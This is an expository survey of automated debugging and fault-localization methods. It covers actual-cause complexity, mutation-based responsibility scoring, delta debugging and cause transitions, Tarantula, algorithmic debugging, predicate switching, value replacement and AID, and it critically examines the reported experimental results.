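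Cheney also argued that better rules of this kind would not solve the problem. A computer can apply them in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the record's size. But deciding what is an actual cause is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can always do it unless P = NP, which is an open question.

### The cost of an exact answer

The difficulty lies in finding a suitable W. With 20 other variables there are about a million sets to consider, and with 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, in *Complexity Results for Structure-Based Causality*, worked out how hard the problem is under the 2001 definition, and later papers did the same for its successors:

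| Definition | Is this one value a cause? | Is this set of values a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two possible values, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | does not arise, since every cause is a single value |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one. Deciding whether a single value is a cause is a problem of this kind under the 2015 definition, because one run of the model is enough to check a proposed W. Under the 2005 definition, even checking a proposed solution can take long, because (b) covers every subset of W and Z. This puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems. For a set of values, AC3 also requires showing that no smaller set would do, and the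 D classes combine the two tasks. Halpern and Pearl thought that causes under their 2005 definition were always single values, but Aleksandrowicz and colleagues note that Halpern later found this to be false.

The degree of responsibility takes somewhat more computation. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* shows that, for models with two-valued variables under the 2001 definition, computing it requires answering a series of NP-complete questions whose number grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

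These results describe the worst cases, and many models are much easier to analyze. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, applied the 2015 definition to models with more than 8,000 variables, checking proposed causes in seconds and finding causes without a proposal in minutes. They wrote the problem as constraints for standard solving software: the outcome must not occur, and every variable outside the proposed cause must either follow its equation or keep its actual value. The software then looks for a solution that changes as few of the proposed variables as possible. The method requires knowing every equation in the model and works only with two-valued variables, whereas programs also store numbers, text and lists.

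Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, gave up exactness to avoid both restrictions. Their basic search only requires being able to run the system with chosen overrides and see whether the outcome still occurs. It tries single overrides, keeps the most promising few, adds another changed or held value to each, and repeats. In the rock-throwing model, no single override saves the bottle. The next round tries 18 combinations, including the one that removes Suzy's throw and holds BH at false.

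This search can miss causes, and its user must supply a measure of how close an unsuccessful override came to changing the outcome. A crashed program's output provides little to measure. In the division example, changing x alone leaves f undefined, but the user can see progress by reading the intermediate value a, which is no longer zero.

### Changing the code instead of a value

*Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) used degrees of responsibility to look for real bugs. Its tool, SoftRex, makes many altered copies of a faulty program, called mutants, and runs the program's tests on each. It then ranks pieces of code by how changes to them affect a failing test.

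A mutant is a different intervention from an override. An override sets v to 3 in one run. A mutant replaces the function that computes v, for example by changing x + 1 to x + 2, and the replacement applies to every input and every pass of a loop. The advantage is that nobody has to know what v should have been, because tests of the final result are enough. SoftRex scores each mutant as follows:

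score = responsibility × V / (1 + λ × distance)

Responsibility is 1/(1 + k) if the failing test now passes, where k is the number of other pieces of code that also had to change. If the test still fails but differently, for example with another error, responsibility is at most 1/2. V is the share of previously passing tests that still pass. Distance is how far the mutant departs from the original code, measured by CodeBERT, a language model trained on programs. The weight λ was 0.05 in the main results. Each piece of code receives the highest score among its mutants.

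The main experiment covered 827 bugs from 17 Java projects in Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs whose locations are known. SoftRex and eight existing formulas ranked code using the same mutants. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the faulty code in the ranking, so a method that always ranks the faulty code first scores 1.

| Method | Bugs ranked first | Bugs in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
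|---|---|---|---|
| SoftRex, full score | 103 | 301 | 0.349 |
| BLMu, the best rival | 89 | 270 | 0.301 |
| Responsibility alone | 50 | 284 | 0.269 |
| Responsibility and V | 75 | 311 | 0.335 |

SoftRex beat every rival on these measures, although it put the faulty code first for only about one bug in eight. But BLMu did slightly better on the average position of the faulty code, with 45.6 against SoftRex's 48.1.

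The degree of responsibility does not explain the lead. On its own, it scored below BLMu and ranked far fewer bugs first, though it placed more in the top ten. Most of the improvement came from V, which penalises changes that break passing tests. BLMu and some other rivals include a similar penalty. The rest came from the distance measure, which mattered most for the top position. Adding it to responsibility without V raised the number of bugs ranked first from 50 to 93.

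A likely reason is that each mutant changed only one place. k was therefore always 0, so responsibility could only be 1, 1/2 or 0, and many pieces of code tied. The experiment also could not test cases like Cheney's, in which two things have to change together, although Navaratnarajah and colleagues give overdetermination as a main reason for using actual causes.

SoftRex's lead in bugs ranked first also comes entirely from one project, the JavaScript compiler Closure, where SoftRex ranked 14 bugs first and none of the eight rivals ranked any. Without Closure, SoftRex and BLMu tie at 89, and BLMu leads in the top ten by 268 to 246. SoftRex's way of combining mutants may have contributed to its lead, since it uses the best mutant for each piece of code while the rival formulas average over all of them. The experiment did not separate the effect of this difference from the effects of the others.

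In another experiment SoftRex chose its own mutants, for samples of bugs from four projects. It replaced a whole block of code with a simple constant such as 0 or 1. If the failing test then behaved differently, it split the block and tried the parts. This comes close to overriding a value, except that the constant applies every time the block runs. The search used about 2.6 times fewer mutants than the exhaustive method, with very uneven results:

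| Project | Mean reciprocal rank, exhaustive mutants | Mean reciprocal rank, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Csv | 0.294 | 0.347 |
| Math | 0.226 | 0.247 |
| JacksonXml | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| Gson | 0.482 | 0.018 |

Guided mutants can change several lines at once, so k can matter, but responsibility alone still did no better. It scored 0.084, compared with 0.163 for BLMu on the same mutants and 0.223 for the full SoftRex score.

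SoftRex's causal model has an arrow from each piece of code straight to the test's outcome, with no intermediate values between them. Navaratnarajah and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out how values pass through a running program. The omission matters even in the two-step pipeline. In the version with v = x + 2 and the faulty step r = 3v − 3, changing the subtracted 3 to 0 makes r correct for every x, but so does changing the 2 in the adding step to 3. Both mutants pass every test of r, and each alters a single digit, so both steps have a responsibility of 1. Reading v would show that it is already correct, so the fault must be in the second step.

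## Swapping variable values between a passing and a failing run

To override a value in a failed run, an investigator has to decide which of thousands of values to change and what to change it to. Delta debugging uses a passing run of the same program to make both choices. It tries only the variables that differ between the two runs, and replaces their values in the failed run with those from the passing run. The investigator has to be able to recognise the failure, but does not need to know what any intermediate value should have been.

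*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applied the method to program inputs. Later that year, *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) applied it to the values inside a running program.

### How the search narrows

The search begins with a list of differences between the passing run and the failing run. A difference between inputs might be one word that only the failing input contains, while a difference between program states is a variable whose value differs between the two runs. We apply a difference by changing the passing run to match the failing run in that one respect. Applying none of the differences leaves the passing run unchanged, and applying all of them produces the failing run.

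After applying some of the differences, an automatic test reports one of three outcomes:

- *fail*, if the original failure occurs
- *pass*, if the program finishes normally without it
- *unresolved*, if anything else happens, such as a different crash

The algorithm keeps two sets of differences, a smaller one that passes and a larger one that fails. The suspects are the differences that are only in the larger set. The algorithm splits the suspects into two parts, and tries adding each part to the smaller set and removing each part from the larger set. Any set that passes becomes the new smaller set, and any set that fails becomes the new larger set, so every pass or fail leaves fewer suspects. If all the tests are unresolved, the algorithm splits the suspects into twice as many parts. The changes are then smaller, so the altered runs stay closer to the two original runs and are less likely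 to go wrong in some new way.

The search stops when the remaining suspects are *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one of them from the larger set does not make the run pass, and adding any one of them to the smaller set does not make it fail.

With k differences and no unresolved tests, the search takes at most about log₂ k tests. If nearly every test is unresolved, it can take k² + 3k. For 871 differences, that is about 10 tests at best and 761,254 at worst.

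### The compiler crash

Zeller's main example is a crash in version 2.95.2 of the GNU C compiler (GCC). The compiler crashed while optimising fail.c, a ten-line program that multiplies numbers in a loop. Zeller counted a test as a failure only if the compiler crashed at the same place in its code, after the same chain of function calls.

The first search was on the input. The passing run compiled an empty file, and each word or symbol of fail.c counted as one difference between the runs. The compiler accepted the program without its function body, and still accepted it when the search restored the lines before the loop. It crashed again when the search restored the loop. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, the only difference left was "+1.0". The program compiles without "+1.0", but removing just the "+" or just the "1.0" produces invalid C, so those two tests were unresolved.

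A user of the compiler can learn from this result how to avoid the crash, but the compiler's developers still don't know what to fix, because "+1.0" is valid C and the code that handles arithmetic is spread throughout the compiler.

Zeller therefore searched the compiler's internal values. The failing run now compiled fail.c and the passing run compiled pass.c, which differ only in "+1.0". A prototype called HOWCOME used the GDB debugger to pause both runs at the same place in the code, copy some values from the failing run into the passing one, and let the passing run continue.

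Copying numbers this way is simple, but copying pointers is not. A pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of other data. In Zeller's example, a pointer holds the address 0x81fc4e4 in the failing run and 0x81fc4a0 in the passing run. If we copy the failing run's address into the passing run, the compiler crashes at once, because the passing run doesn't have the same data at that address.

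HOWCOME avoids this by describing each state as a *memory graph*. Each node is a value, and each edge is a way to get from one value to another, such as following a pointer or selecting a field of a record. HOWCOME starts from the program's named variables and follows every edge to all the data they lead to. It can then describe a value by the path to it, which means the same thing in both runs even if the addresses differ.

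The graphs also show differences in structure. Suppose a list holds 14, 15, 18 and 22 in the failing run and 14, 18, 20 and 22 in the passing run. HOWCOME matches the shared parts of the two graphs and finds two differences, one that creates the element 15 and one that deletes the element 20. It can apply either without the other. Finding the largest shared part is NP-complete, so for large graphs HOWCOME traverses both from the top and finds a large shared part that may not be the largest.

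Zeller compared the runs at three moments:

| Moment | Values in the passing run | Differences | Tests | Difference that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | 27,139 | 1 | 0 | name of the input file |
| Midway, before combining instructions | 42,991 | 871 | 44 | an extra PLUS node |
| Shortly before the crash | 47,071 | 1,224 | 15 | a pointer that creates a cycle |

At the middle moment, the search began by copying 436 values, half of those that differed, into the passing run. The compiler stopped with an error about its inconsistent state. Copying the other half gave no useful result either. The search then tried 218 at a time and kept reducing the number until some runs passed. After 44 tests, one difference remained. The compiler represents the program it is translating as a tree of operations, and in the failing run the tree had an extra node, labelled PLUS, for the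 addition in "+1.0".

By the last moment, a pointer had made one node of the tree its own grandchild. A function that descends the tree therefore never reached the bottom and kept calling itself until the compiler crashed.

Zeller calls such a sequence a *cause-effect chain*. The file name led to the PLUS node, the PLUS node led to the cycle, and the cycle led to the crash. Changing any of them prevents the crash, so the experiments alone do not show which one to correct. Zeller judged the PLUS node right, since the source code contains an addition, and the cycle wrong, since a tree should not have one. Three more searches between those two points in the run led to seven lines of the compiler. These lines rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c but used the same piece of memory for both copies of c. The next release, 2.95.3, fixed the error by making a real copy.

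Zeller was surprised that a program could run with so many borrowed values. It works partly because the values come from a real run, so they often fit together, and partly because the test filters out bad combinations. If the program does something that neither original run did, the outcome is unresolved and the search tries something else. In smaller trials with four other programs, including GDB itself, every search ended with a single difference, after at most 42 tests.

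### How the cause moves through a run

In the compiler example, a person still had to decide where to look between the three moments. Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, automated this step. They looked for *cause transitions*, the moments when the cause of the failure moves from one variable to another. The code that runs at such a moment created the new cause, so it may contain the defect.

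In the example, the failing run of the sorting program is given 11 and 14 and prints "0 11". The passing run correctly sorts 9, 8 and 7. When the sorting routine starts, the two runs differ in 12 values. The table shows four of them and one value that is the same in both runs. The list is called a, and its first element is a[0].

| Variable | Passing run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| size | 4 | 3 |
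| a[0] | 9 | 11 |
| a[1] | 8 | 14 |
| a[2] | 7 | 0 |
| a[3] | 1961 | 1961 |

Because *size* is one too large in both runs, the routine also sorts a stray number, which is 1961 in the passing run and 0 in the failing run.

The test fails if the output contains a zero. Delta debugging first copies six of the 12 values, including *size*, into the passing run. No zero appears, so those six are not needed to produce the failure. The search eventually arrives at a[2]. Setting it to 0 in the passing run prints "0 8 9", and setting it to 7 in the failing run prints "7 11".

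So a[2] is a cause of the zero, but its value is not wrong. The user entered only two numbers, so a[2] is not part of the list, and the program's design does not specify what that memory should contain. The infected value is *size*. Swapping values cannot reveal this, because *size* is wrong in the passing run too. If we copy the passing run's value, 4, into the failing run, the routine sorts two stray numbers instead of one and the program still prints "0 11". The correct value, 2, appears in neither run, so only someone who knows what *size* should be can try it. The output "7 11" counts as a pass because it has no zero, although the correct output is "11 14".

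To find the cause transitions, Cleve and Zeller repeat the delta debugging search at different moments in the run. They start with the first statement, where the cause is *argc*, the number of words in the user's command. They also examine the last moment before the program prints the zero, where the cause is a[0]. Since the causes differ, there must be at least one transition in between. They then examine a moment between the two, preferring function calls, and find a[2]. This leaves two intervals to search. If the cause is the same at both ends of an interval, they skip it, and otherwise they keep dividing it. The search examines 12 moments, of which the table shows nine:

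| Step | What the program does next | Cause of the zero | Order examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts | argc = 3 | 2nd |
| 8 | checks whether to read another number | argc = 3 | 12th |
| 11 | calls the sorting routine | a[2] = 0 | 3rd |
| 26 | checks whether a number has to move | a[2] = 0 | 4th |
| 29 | copies a number from the list into v | a[2] = 0 | 10th |
| 30 | looks for the right place for v | v = 0 | 8th |
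| 36 | puts v into the list | v = 0 | 7th |
| 37 | goes on to the next number | a[0] = 0 | 6th |
| 44 | checks whether to print a number | a[0] = 0 | 1st |

The cause therefore passes from *argc* to a[2] between steps 8 and 11, from a[2] to v at step 29, and from v to a[0] at step 36. The defect is in the first interval, on the line that passes *argc* instead of *argc* − 1 to the sorting routine. The search cannot narrow that interval further because only the passing run reads a third number at that point, so there are no matching states to compare. The other two transitions are in the sorting routine, where the code is correct.

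For a run with n steps and m cause transitions, this takes roughly m log n delta debugging searches, each with many tests. Analyzing the compiler crash took about 12 hours, mostly because GDB was slow at reading and changing values. The search found nine transitions in 338,000 lines of code. The last was on a line that only returns a result, and the defect was in the code that had just computed that result. The search could not identify that code directly because only the failing run had executed it.

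### The 2005 evaluation

Cleve and Zeller tested the method on the Siemens suite, a standard collection of seven C programs of 170 to 560 lines. Other researchers had made 132 versions of these programs, each with one deliberate defect, and 129 were usable.

Each method identifies some suspicious places in the code. The evaluation assumes that a programmer starts there and works outwards through statements that affect one another until they reach the defect. The score is the share of the program they don't have to examine, so 90% means they examine a tenth of it. A score of 100% means the method pinpointed the defect.

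The best earlier method on these programs was *nearest neighbour*, by Renieris and Reiss. It finds the passing run whose executed code is most similar to that of the failing run, and marks the code where the two differ.

| Method | Defect pinpointed | Score of 90% or better |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 16.51% |
| Cause transitions | 4.65% | 26.36% |
| Cause transitions, skipping irrelevant code | 5.43% | 35.66% |
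| Cause transitions, recognising infected values | 4.55% | 30.91% |

The paper's abstract claims that cause transitions locate defects "twice as well as the best methods known so far". This claim rests on the variant that skips irrelevant code, which reached 90% about 2.2 times as often as nearest neighbour. In that variant, the programmer ignores any statement that could neither have produced the value at a transition nor have combined with it later to cause the failure. Without this step, cause transitions reached 90% about 1.6 times as often. The last variant assumes that the programmer can recognise an infected value on sight.

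Even 4.65% is only six of the 129 programs. In 45% of runs, every method scored 60% or lower, so the programmer would have to read at least two-fifths of the program. Cleve and Zeller suggest that no method can predict the location of some defects. For instance, if a programmer forgot to give a variable its starting value, the missing line could go almost anywhere before the variable's first use.

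The choice of runs also favoured cause transitions. For each faulty program, Cleve and Zeller picked a failing run at random, but then chose the passing run that gave the most cause transitions, and so the most places to start looking. They report that the method still beat nearest neighbour with a randomly chosen passing run, but give no figures. They also took the nearest-neighbour results from the earlier paper, where the percentages are all multiples of 1/109, so those results probably cover 109 cases instead of 129.

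The lead did not last the year. In November 2005, Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, reported that Tarantula consistently did better on the same programs. Tarantula does not override anything. It records which lines each test executes, and scores each line as follows:

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

F is the share of failing tests that execute the line, and P is the share of passing tests that do. In Jones and Harrold's example, a program should print the middle of three numbers. The only failing test and one of the five passing tests execute the faulty line, so that line scores 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83, the highest score in the program.

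For the Siemens programs, a simple count over many tests located defects better than swapping values and took less computation, but this does not show that counting is better than intervening in general. Tarantula used all of a program's tests, while the search for cause transitions compared one failing run with one passing run. Tarantula also cannot distinguish between lines that every test executes. In the sorting program, every run executes the defective line, so it would score 0.5, like every other line that always runs.

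### What the method needs

Zeller defines the cause of a failure as a minimal difference between what happened and the closest possible situation in which the failure would not have happened. Delta debugging uses the passing run in place of that closest situation, so its results depend on which passing run the investigator has. It can identify a variable as a cause only if the variable exists in both runs and has different values. If a program fails on every input, there is no passing run to compare with the failing one.

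The method also finds only one cause when there may be several. Cheney's division formula fails at x = 1 and y = 0. If the passing run has x = 3 and y = 2, copying x = 1 into it makes the denominator zero, so the search stops and reports x. But correcting x alone would not repair the failing run. Pausing both runs just before the division gives a more useful answer. By then, copying x or y has no effect, so the search reports the denominator, d = 0.

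The two runs must also be at the same point in the code, reached through the same function calls, because otherwise they have different local variables. Cleve and Zeller call states that don't meet this condition incomparable. This is a serious restriction because a defect often sends the failing run down a path that the passing run never takes, as in the compiler.

Zeller lists other difficulties. In numerical and cryptographic programs, the outcome may depend on a large part of the state, and the search may run many tests and still fail to narrow the difference. Some differences lie outside the program's memory. For example, two runs may use the same number to refer to different files. C does not record how many items a pointer points to, so HOWCOME's successor had to guess the number.

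### Later work

Researchers worked on several of these problems over the next decade. In *Memory Indexing*, Sumner and Zhang gave matching pieces of memory the same label in different runs, so that a tool can copy values between runs more reliably. In *Selecting Peers For Execution Comparison*, Sumner, Bao and Zhang (2011) used 20 real bugs to compare five ways of finding a suitable passing run. They judged each passing run by its similarity to a run of the corrected program, which would be the ideal run to compare against but is not available until someone has fixed the bug. In *Comparative Causality*, Sumner and Zhang objected that a run with values from two other runs may behave like neither.

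Recent research on delta debugging has mostly returned to inputs, usually with the aim of shrinking a failing input as far as possible. Shrinking assumes that if part of an input causes the failure, any larger part that contains it will too, which is not always true. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, use earlier tests to estimate how far this is true of a particular input, and skip tests that are unlikely to help. Shrinking also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the method to systems in which it may not, following earlier work on software that controls lifts. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) uses the many passing and failing inputs produced during shrinking as tests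 for a counting method like Tarantula.

Surveys still cover state swapping. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) describes it and criticises it for relying on a single passing run that is similar to the failing one.

Zeller's group has tried to obtain similar chains without swapping values. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) presents FORECAST, a tool for repair agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a bug report, explore the code and write a fix. FORECAST runs the failing tests and some passing tests that share code with them. It records details such as which branches each run takes and how its values compare. At each function call, it picks the detail that best separates failing runs from passing ones, then lists these details in the order they occur.

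Smytzek and colleagues call the result a cause chain, but they say it does not prove causation, because FORECAST never alters the program's state to check. A detail can also separate passing from failing runs perfectly by chance. The best possible separation score appears in 91% of the chains, often because there is only one failing test.

The chains nevertheless helped the agents a great deal. Smytzek and colleagues tried five agents on 300 real bug reports from Python projects, each with two language models:

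| Model | Bugs fixed without the chain | Bugs fixed with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 31.2% | 56.1% |

Further tests with Qwen3.5 and two of the agents suggest that the content of the chains matters. A chain from a different bug did not help, and most of the benefit disappeared when the causes were in random order or the chain listed only their locations. Replacing "leads to" with the neutral "then" made no significant difference, so the gain did not depend on presenting the list as causal.

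The chains often did not include the defect. In two samples of 50 bugs that agents had fixed with a chain, only 16 chains in one sample and 12 in the other included a cause on the way to the defect, and about half of all the chains had nothing close to it. Smytzek and colleagues think the chains help by showing an agent which code the failing test uses and how its values and branches differ from those of a passing run. They did not try chains whose links had been checked by swapping values, so the experiment does not show whether proven causes would help the agents more.

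## Telling the defect from its consequences

An investigator can fix any wrong output by overriding the program's final value with the right answer. Overriding an earlier value often works too, because the later steps then compute the output from the corrected value. An override that fixes the output therefore shows that the failure depended on the overridden value, but the step that computed that value may be correct.

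Suppose a program works out a customer's monthly payment. The customer orders four items at 25 each, with a 10% discount, a delivery charge of 10 and 20% tax, and pays in four instalments. The defect is in the discount step, which adds 10% instead of subtracting it.

| Step | Right value | Value in the failed run | Instalment after overriding this step with its right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotal | 100 | 100 | 36 |
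| Discount | 90 | 110 | 30 |
| Delivery | 100 | 120 | 30 |
| Tax | 120 | 144 | 30 |
| Instalment | 30 | 36 | 30 |

The instalment should be 30, but the program returns 36. Four of the five overrides correct the result, although only one step is defective. The fifth, which overrides the subtotal, can also correct it if the investigator tries wrong values as well as right ones. Setting the subtotal to 81.82 makes the discount step return 90, and the instalment is again 30.

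A better criterion is that a step is defective if it receives correct values and returns a wrong one. Only the discount step does this. The three steps after it also return wrong values, but they receive wrong values and handle them correctly. The delivery step, for example, should add 10, and it receives 110 and returns 120.

To use this criterion, an investigator must know the right values in the second column. Knowing only that the instalment should be 30 isn't enough to identify the faulty step, because every step has some value that would bring the output to 30. With the right values, overriding identifies the same step as reading, since the discount is the earliest value whose correction repairs the output.

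### Causes and errors

In *When Abstraction Fails*, Zeller (2005) distinguishes causes, which experiments can find, from errors, which are deviations from what is right. Recognising an error therefore requires a specification.

Specifications usually cover a program's inputs and outputs but only some of the values in between. A specification that caught every infected value would be as complex as the program and as likely to contain mistakes. In practice, programmers decide what is right while they examine the code. Zeller concludes that locating a defect is equivalent to writing a correct program.

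Even Zeller's diagnosis of the sorting program assumes that *size* should be the number of items in the list. A programmer could instead change the sorting routine to expect one more than the number of items, or reduce *argc* before the call. Either change would make the program sort correctly, so the location of the defect depends on which repair the programmer chooses.

Zeller is right that experiments cannot reveal what a programmer intended, but locating a defect usually takes less knowledge than writing a correct program. Anyone who understands discounts can see that 110 is too much for goods worth 100, even if they could not write the rest of the program. The oracle only has to judge values from one failed run, and choosing the questions well can leave only a handful to judge.

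### Asking an oracle about intermediate results

Ehud Shapiro introduced algorithmic debugging in the early 1980s. An oracle, usually the programmer, tells the debugger whether particular intermediate results are right, and the debugger uses the answers to narrow the search for the defect.

In a simple sequence of steps, the debugger asks whether the middle value is correct. If it is wrong, the search continues in the first half; otherwise, it continues in the second. Either way, the remaining part starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one, so at least one of its steps must turn a correct value into a wrong one. In the payment program, the debugger might ask about the value after delivery (wrong), then the subtotal (correct), then the discounted price (wrong). Those three answers identify the discount step. A sequence of 1,000 steps would need about ten questions.

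Most programs consist of functions that call other functions, so their calls form a tree. The debugger picks a call that contains about half of the remaining calls and checks whether its result is right for the values it received. If the result is wrong, the search continues inside that call. If it is right, the debugger discards the call and everything inside it. The search ends at a call that returned a wrong result even though every call it made returned a right one, so the defect must be in the called function's own code.

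Algorithmic debugging needs no overrides, but its questions can be hard to answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Enlightened Debugging* (2018) that a call may read and change a large part of a program's state, and the programmer has to judge whether all of it is right. Their tool, Enlighten, lets the programmer mark individual values as right or wrong. It chooses its questions using a version of Ochiai, a counting formula similar to Tarantula, and gives priority to values that influenced others already known to be wrong.

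In an example from the paper, a test adds an item to a list, clears the list, tries to remove an item and then looks at the last item. The program should report that there is none, but it crashes. Enlighten asks three questions:

1. It asks about the call that cleared the list, which only the failing test made. That call correctly set the number of items to 0.
2. It asks about the call that looked at the last item. That call received −1 as the number of items, so its input was already wrong.
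3. It asks about the call that removed an item. That call received 0 and changed it to −1, so the defect is there. The code does not check whether the list is empty.

Li and colleagues tested Enlighten on 1,807 defects in three Java programs, leaving out defects that the counting formula already ranked first. A simulated programmer answered the questions by repeating each call in the corrected version of the program and comparing the results. Enlighten located over 96% of the defects with at most ten answers.

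However, 1,780 of these defects were small artificial changes to the code. Enlighten found 23 of the 27 real defects (85%) with at most ten answers. It needed 16 to 28 answers for three others and failed to find the last one within 100. When the simulated programmer accepted wrong values as right 30% of the time, Enlighten needed about 43% more answers but still found nearly all the defects it had found before.

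The simulated programmer could consult the corrected program, which nobody has while debugging. A second experiment therefore used 24 graduate students and four real defects. Each student looked for one defect with Enlighten and another with their preferred debugging methods.

| | Own methods | Enlighten |
|---|---|---|
| Easier defects located | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time | 15.5 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
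| Harder defects located | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time when successful | 23.2 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

Most of the students needed the same number of answers as the simulated programmer, but they had help with the specification. Participants in pilot studies had given up because they did not understand the code, so the researchers answered the students' general questions about what its functions were supposed to do. Students had this help with either method, so the comparison is fair, but Enlighten may be less useful to someone who has nobody to ask.

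### Flipping one branch decision

An oracle for the final output is much easier to find than one for the intermediate values, since a failing test usually specifies the expected result. With only this oracle, an investigator can override intermediate values and see which changes repair the output, but even a single number has an enormous range of possible values to try.

*Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching* (Zhang, Gupta and Gupta, 2006) reduced the search by overriding only branch decisions, in which a program tests a condition to choose which code to run next. The condition is either true or false, so each decision has only one alternative to try. Predicate switching repeats the failed run, flipping a different single decision each time, until the output is right.

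One of their examples is a faulty version of flex, a program that generates code for splitting text into meaningful units. It prints a 1 where it should print a 0, because one branch decision selects the wrong print instruction. Flipping that decision repairs the output, but the condition itself is correct. It tests a wrong value because an earlier line uses base[i+1] instead of base[i]. The programmer has to trace the value back to find that line.

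If the failure is a crash, avoiding the crashing instruction does not count as a repair, because the defect may still be there. The program has to reach that instruction and execute it without crashing.

The search order greatly affects how many attempts it takes to find a useful branch decision to flip. One failed run of make, a program that builds software from source files, contained 166,837 branch decisions. Zhang and colleagues needed 155,492 attempts when they flipped the decisions in reverse order. They needed 102 when they started with decisions that connect the part of the input that triggers the failure to the wrong output, trying those closest to the output first.

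They tested the method on 20 defects in common Unix programs. Twelve were real defects that users or researchers had reported, and eight were artificial defects in flex. A single flip repaired the output or prevented the crash in 15 cases. The defects in those cases were in various places:

| Location of the defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| The condition of the flipped branch | 4 |
| Earlier code that influenced the branch | 7 |
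| Later code that the branch influenced | 3 |
| Neither the branch nor any code connected to it | 1 |

The flipped branch was therefore usually not the defect. In the three cases where the defect came later, flipping the branch could help by steering the program away from the defective code. Still, the branch was a useful place to start. In the six artificial cases with a successful flip, the programmer had to examine at most three statements, working outwards from the branch.

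Fourteen of the fifteen successful searches took less than 35 seconds each, and the other took about half an hour. The five failed searches took up to six hours because they had to try every decision. In three of them, the defect was too complex for a single flip to repair. In the other two, the defect was in the calculation of the output and did not affect any branch. Predicate switching would also fail on the payment program, which has no branches to flip.

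### Borrowing values from other tests

*Fault localization using value replacement* (Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta, 2008) describes a method that can also change numbers. Each time the failed run executes a statement, the method tries the values that the same statement used or produced in the program's other tests, and checks whether the final output becomes correct. Because the replacement values come from those tests, nobody has to know what any intermediate value should be.

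Replacing values at many correct statements will also repair the output. A defective statement must take part in every failure it causes, but its consequences may differ between runs, so the method uses several failing runs. It scores each statement by the number of runs in which at least one replacement there repaired the output, and breaks ties with Tarantula's score.

This helps only a little in the payment program. Suppose some customers pay in instalments and others pay all at once, and the tests supply all the necessary values. Every failing run would count against the discount step, but only some would count against the instalment step. The subtotal, delivery and tax steps would still tie with the discount step, because every order goes through them.

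Real programs often have more varied paths. On 129 faulty versions of the Siemens programs, value replacement ranked the defective statement first, with no ties, in 39 cases, compared with 5 for Tarantula. Cause transitions had done worse than Tarantula on these programs, so this result is evidence that the weakness was in that method and not in overriding values generally.

Value replacement works less well if a program has several defects, because different runs may then fail for different reasons and no defective statement is involved in all of them. In 2009, Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta, in *Effective and Efficient Localization of Multiple Faults Using Value Replacement*, tried three ways of dealing with this:

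- rank the statements once and use the same list to find every defect
- repeat the whole analysis each time the programmer fixes a defect
- repeat only the part of the analysis that the latest fix might have changed

They tested these on 113 versions of the Siemens programs with five defects each. The score was the share of the ranked statements that the programmer would not have to examine. For tcas, an aircraft-separation program, the average score was 69% with a single ranking, 78% with partial repetition and 83% with full repetition. When each defect was the only one in the program, the average was 84%. Full repetition also had the best average for the other six programs, and a single ranking had the worst.

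The method requires many runs. In the earlier experiments with single defects, finding the defect took over 14 hours in the worst case. Jeffrey and colleagues cut this to 27 minutes by copying the paused program at each statement, so they didn't have to rerun everything before it, and by testing several replacements at once. But the Siemens programs have only a few hundred lines each, and they regard larger programs as an open problem.

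### Failures that come and go

Some programs fail only occasionally, even with the same input. This often happens in programs with several threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time), because the result may depend on which thread reaches a shared variable first. Such failures are hard to reproduce, but the successful runs show what a normal run on that input looks like, which partly makes up for the lack of an oracle.

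*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) describes AID, a method for telling a program's defect from its consequences. AID records events such as "this function returned nothing" or "two threads used this variable at once", and keeps those that occurred in every failed run and in no successful one. Most of these events are usually side effects of the defect. AID orders them by time, since a cause cannot come after its effect, and then overrides groups of them to make the program behave as it did in the successful runs. For example, it can force a function to return its usual value, or add a delay or a lock that keeps two threads apart.

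If the failure still occurs, AID discards every event in the group. If the failure stops, at least one of them was a cause, so AID divides the group and tries again. It also learns about events that it did not override:

- If overriding event A prevents the failure but a later event B still happens, B is not enough to produce the failure, so AID discards B.
- If overriding A prevents B but not the failure, neither was necessary for the failure, so AID discards both.

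In an example with 11 suspicious events, AID needs eight rounds of overrides to find the three events that lead to the failure. Testing each event separately would take 11 rounds.

Fariha and colleagues tested AID on three open-source applications and three from Microsoft. They compared it with ordinary group testing, which also divides groups but does not use the order of events and gives information only about the events it overrides.

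| Application | Suspicious events | Events on the causal path | Rounds with AID | Rounds with group testing, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
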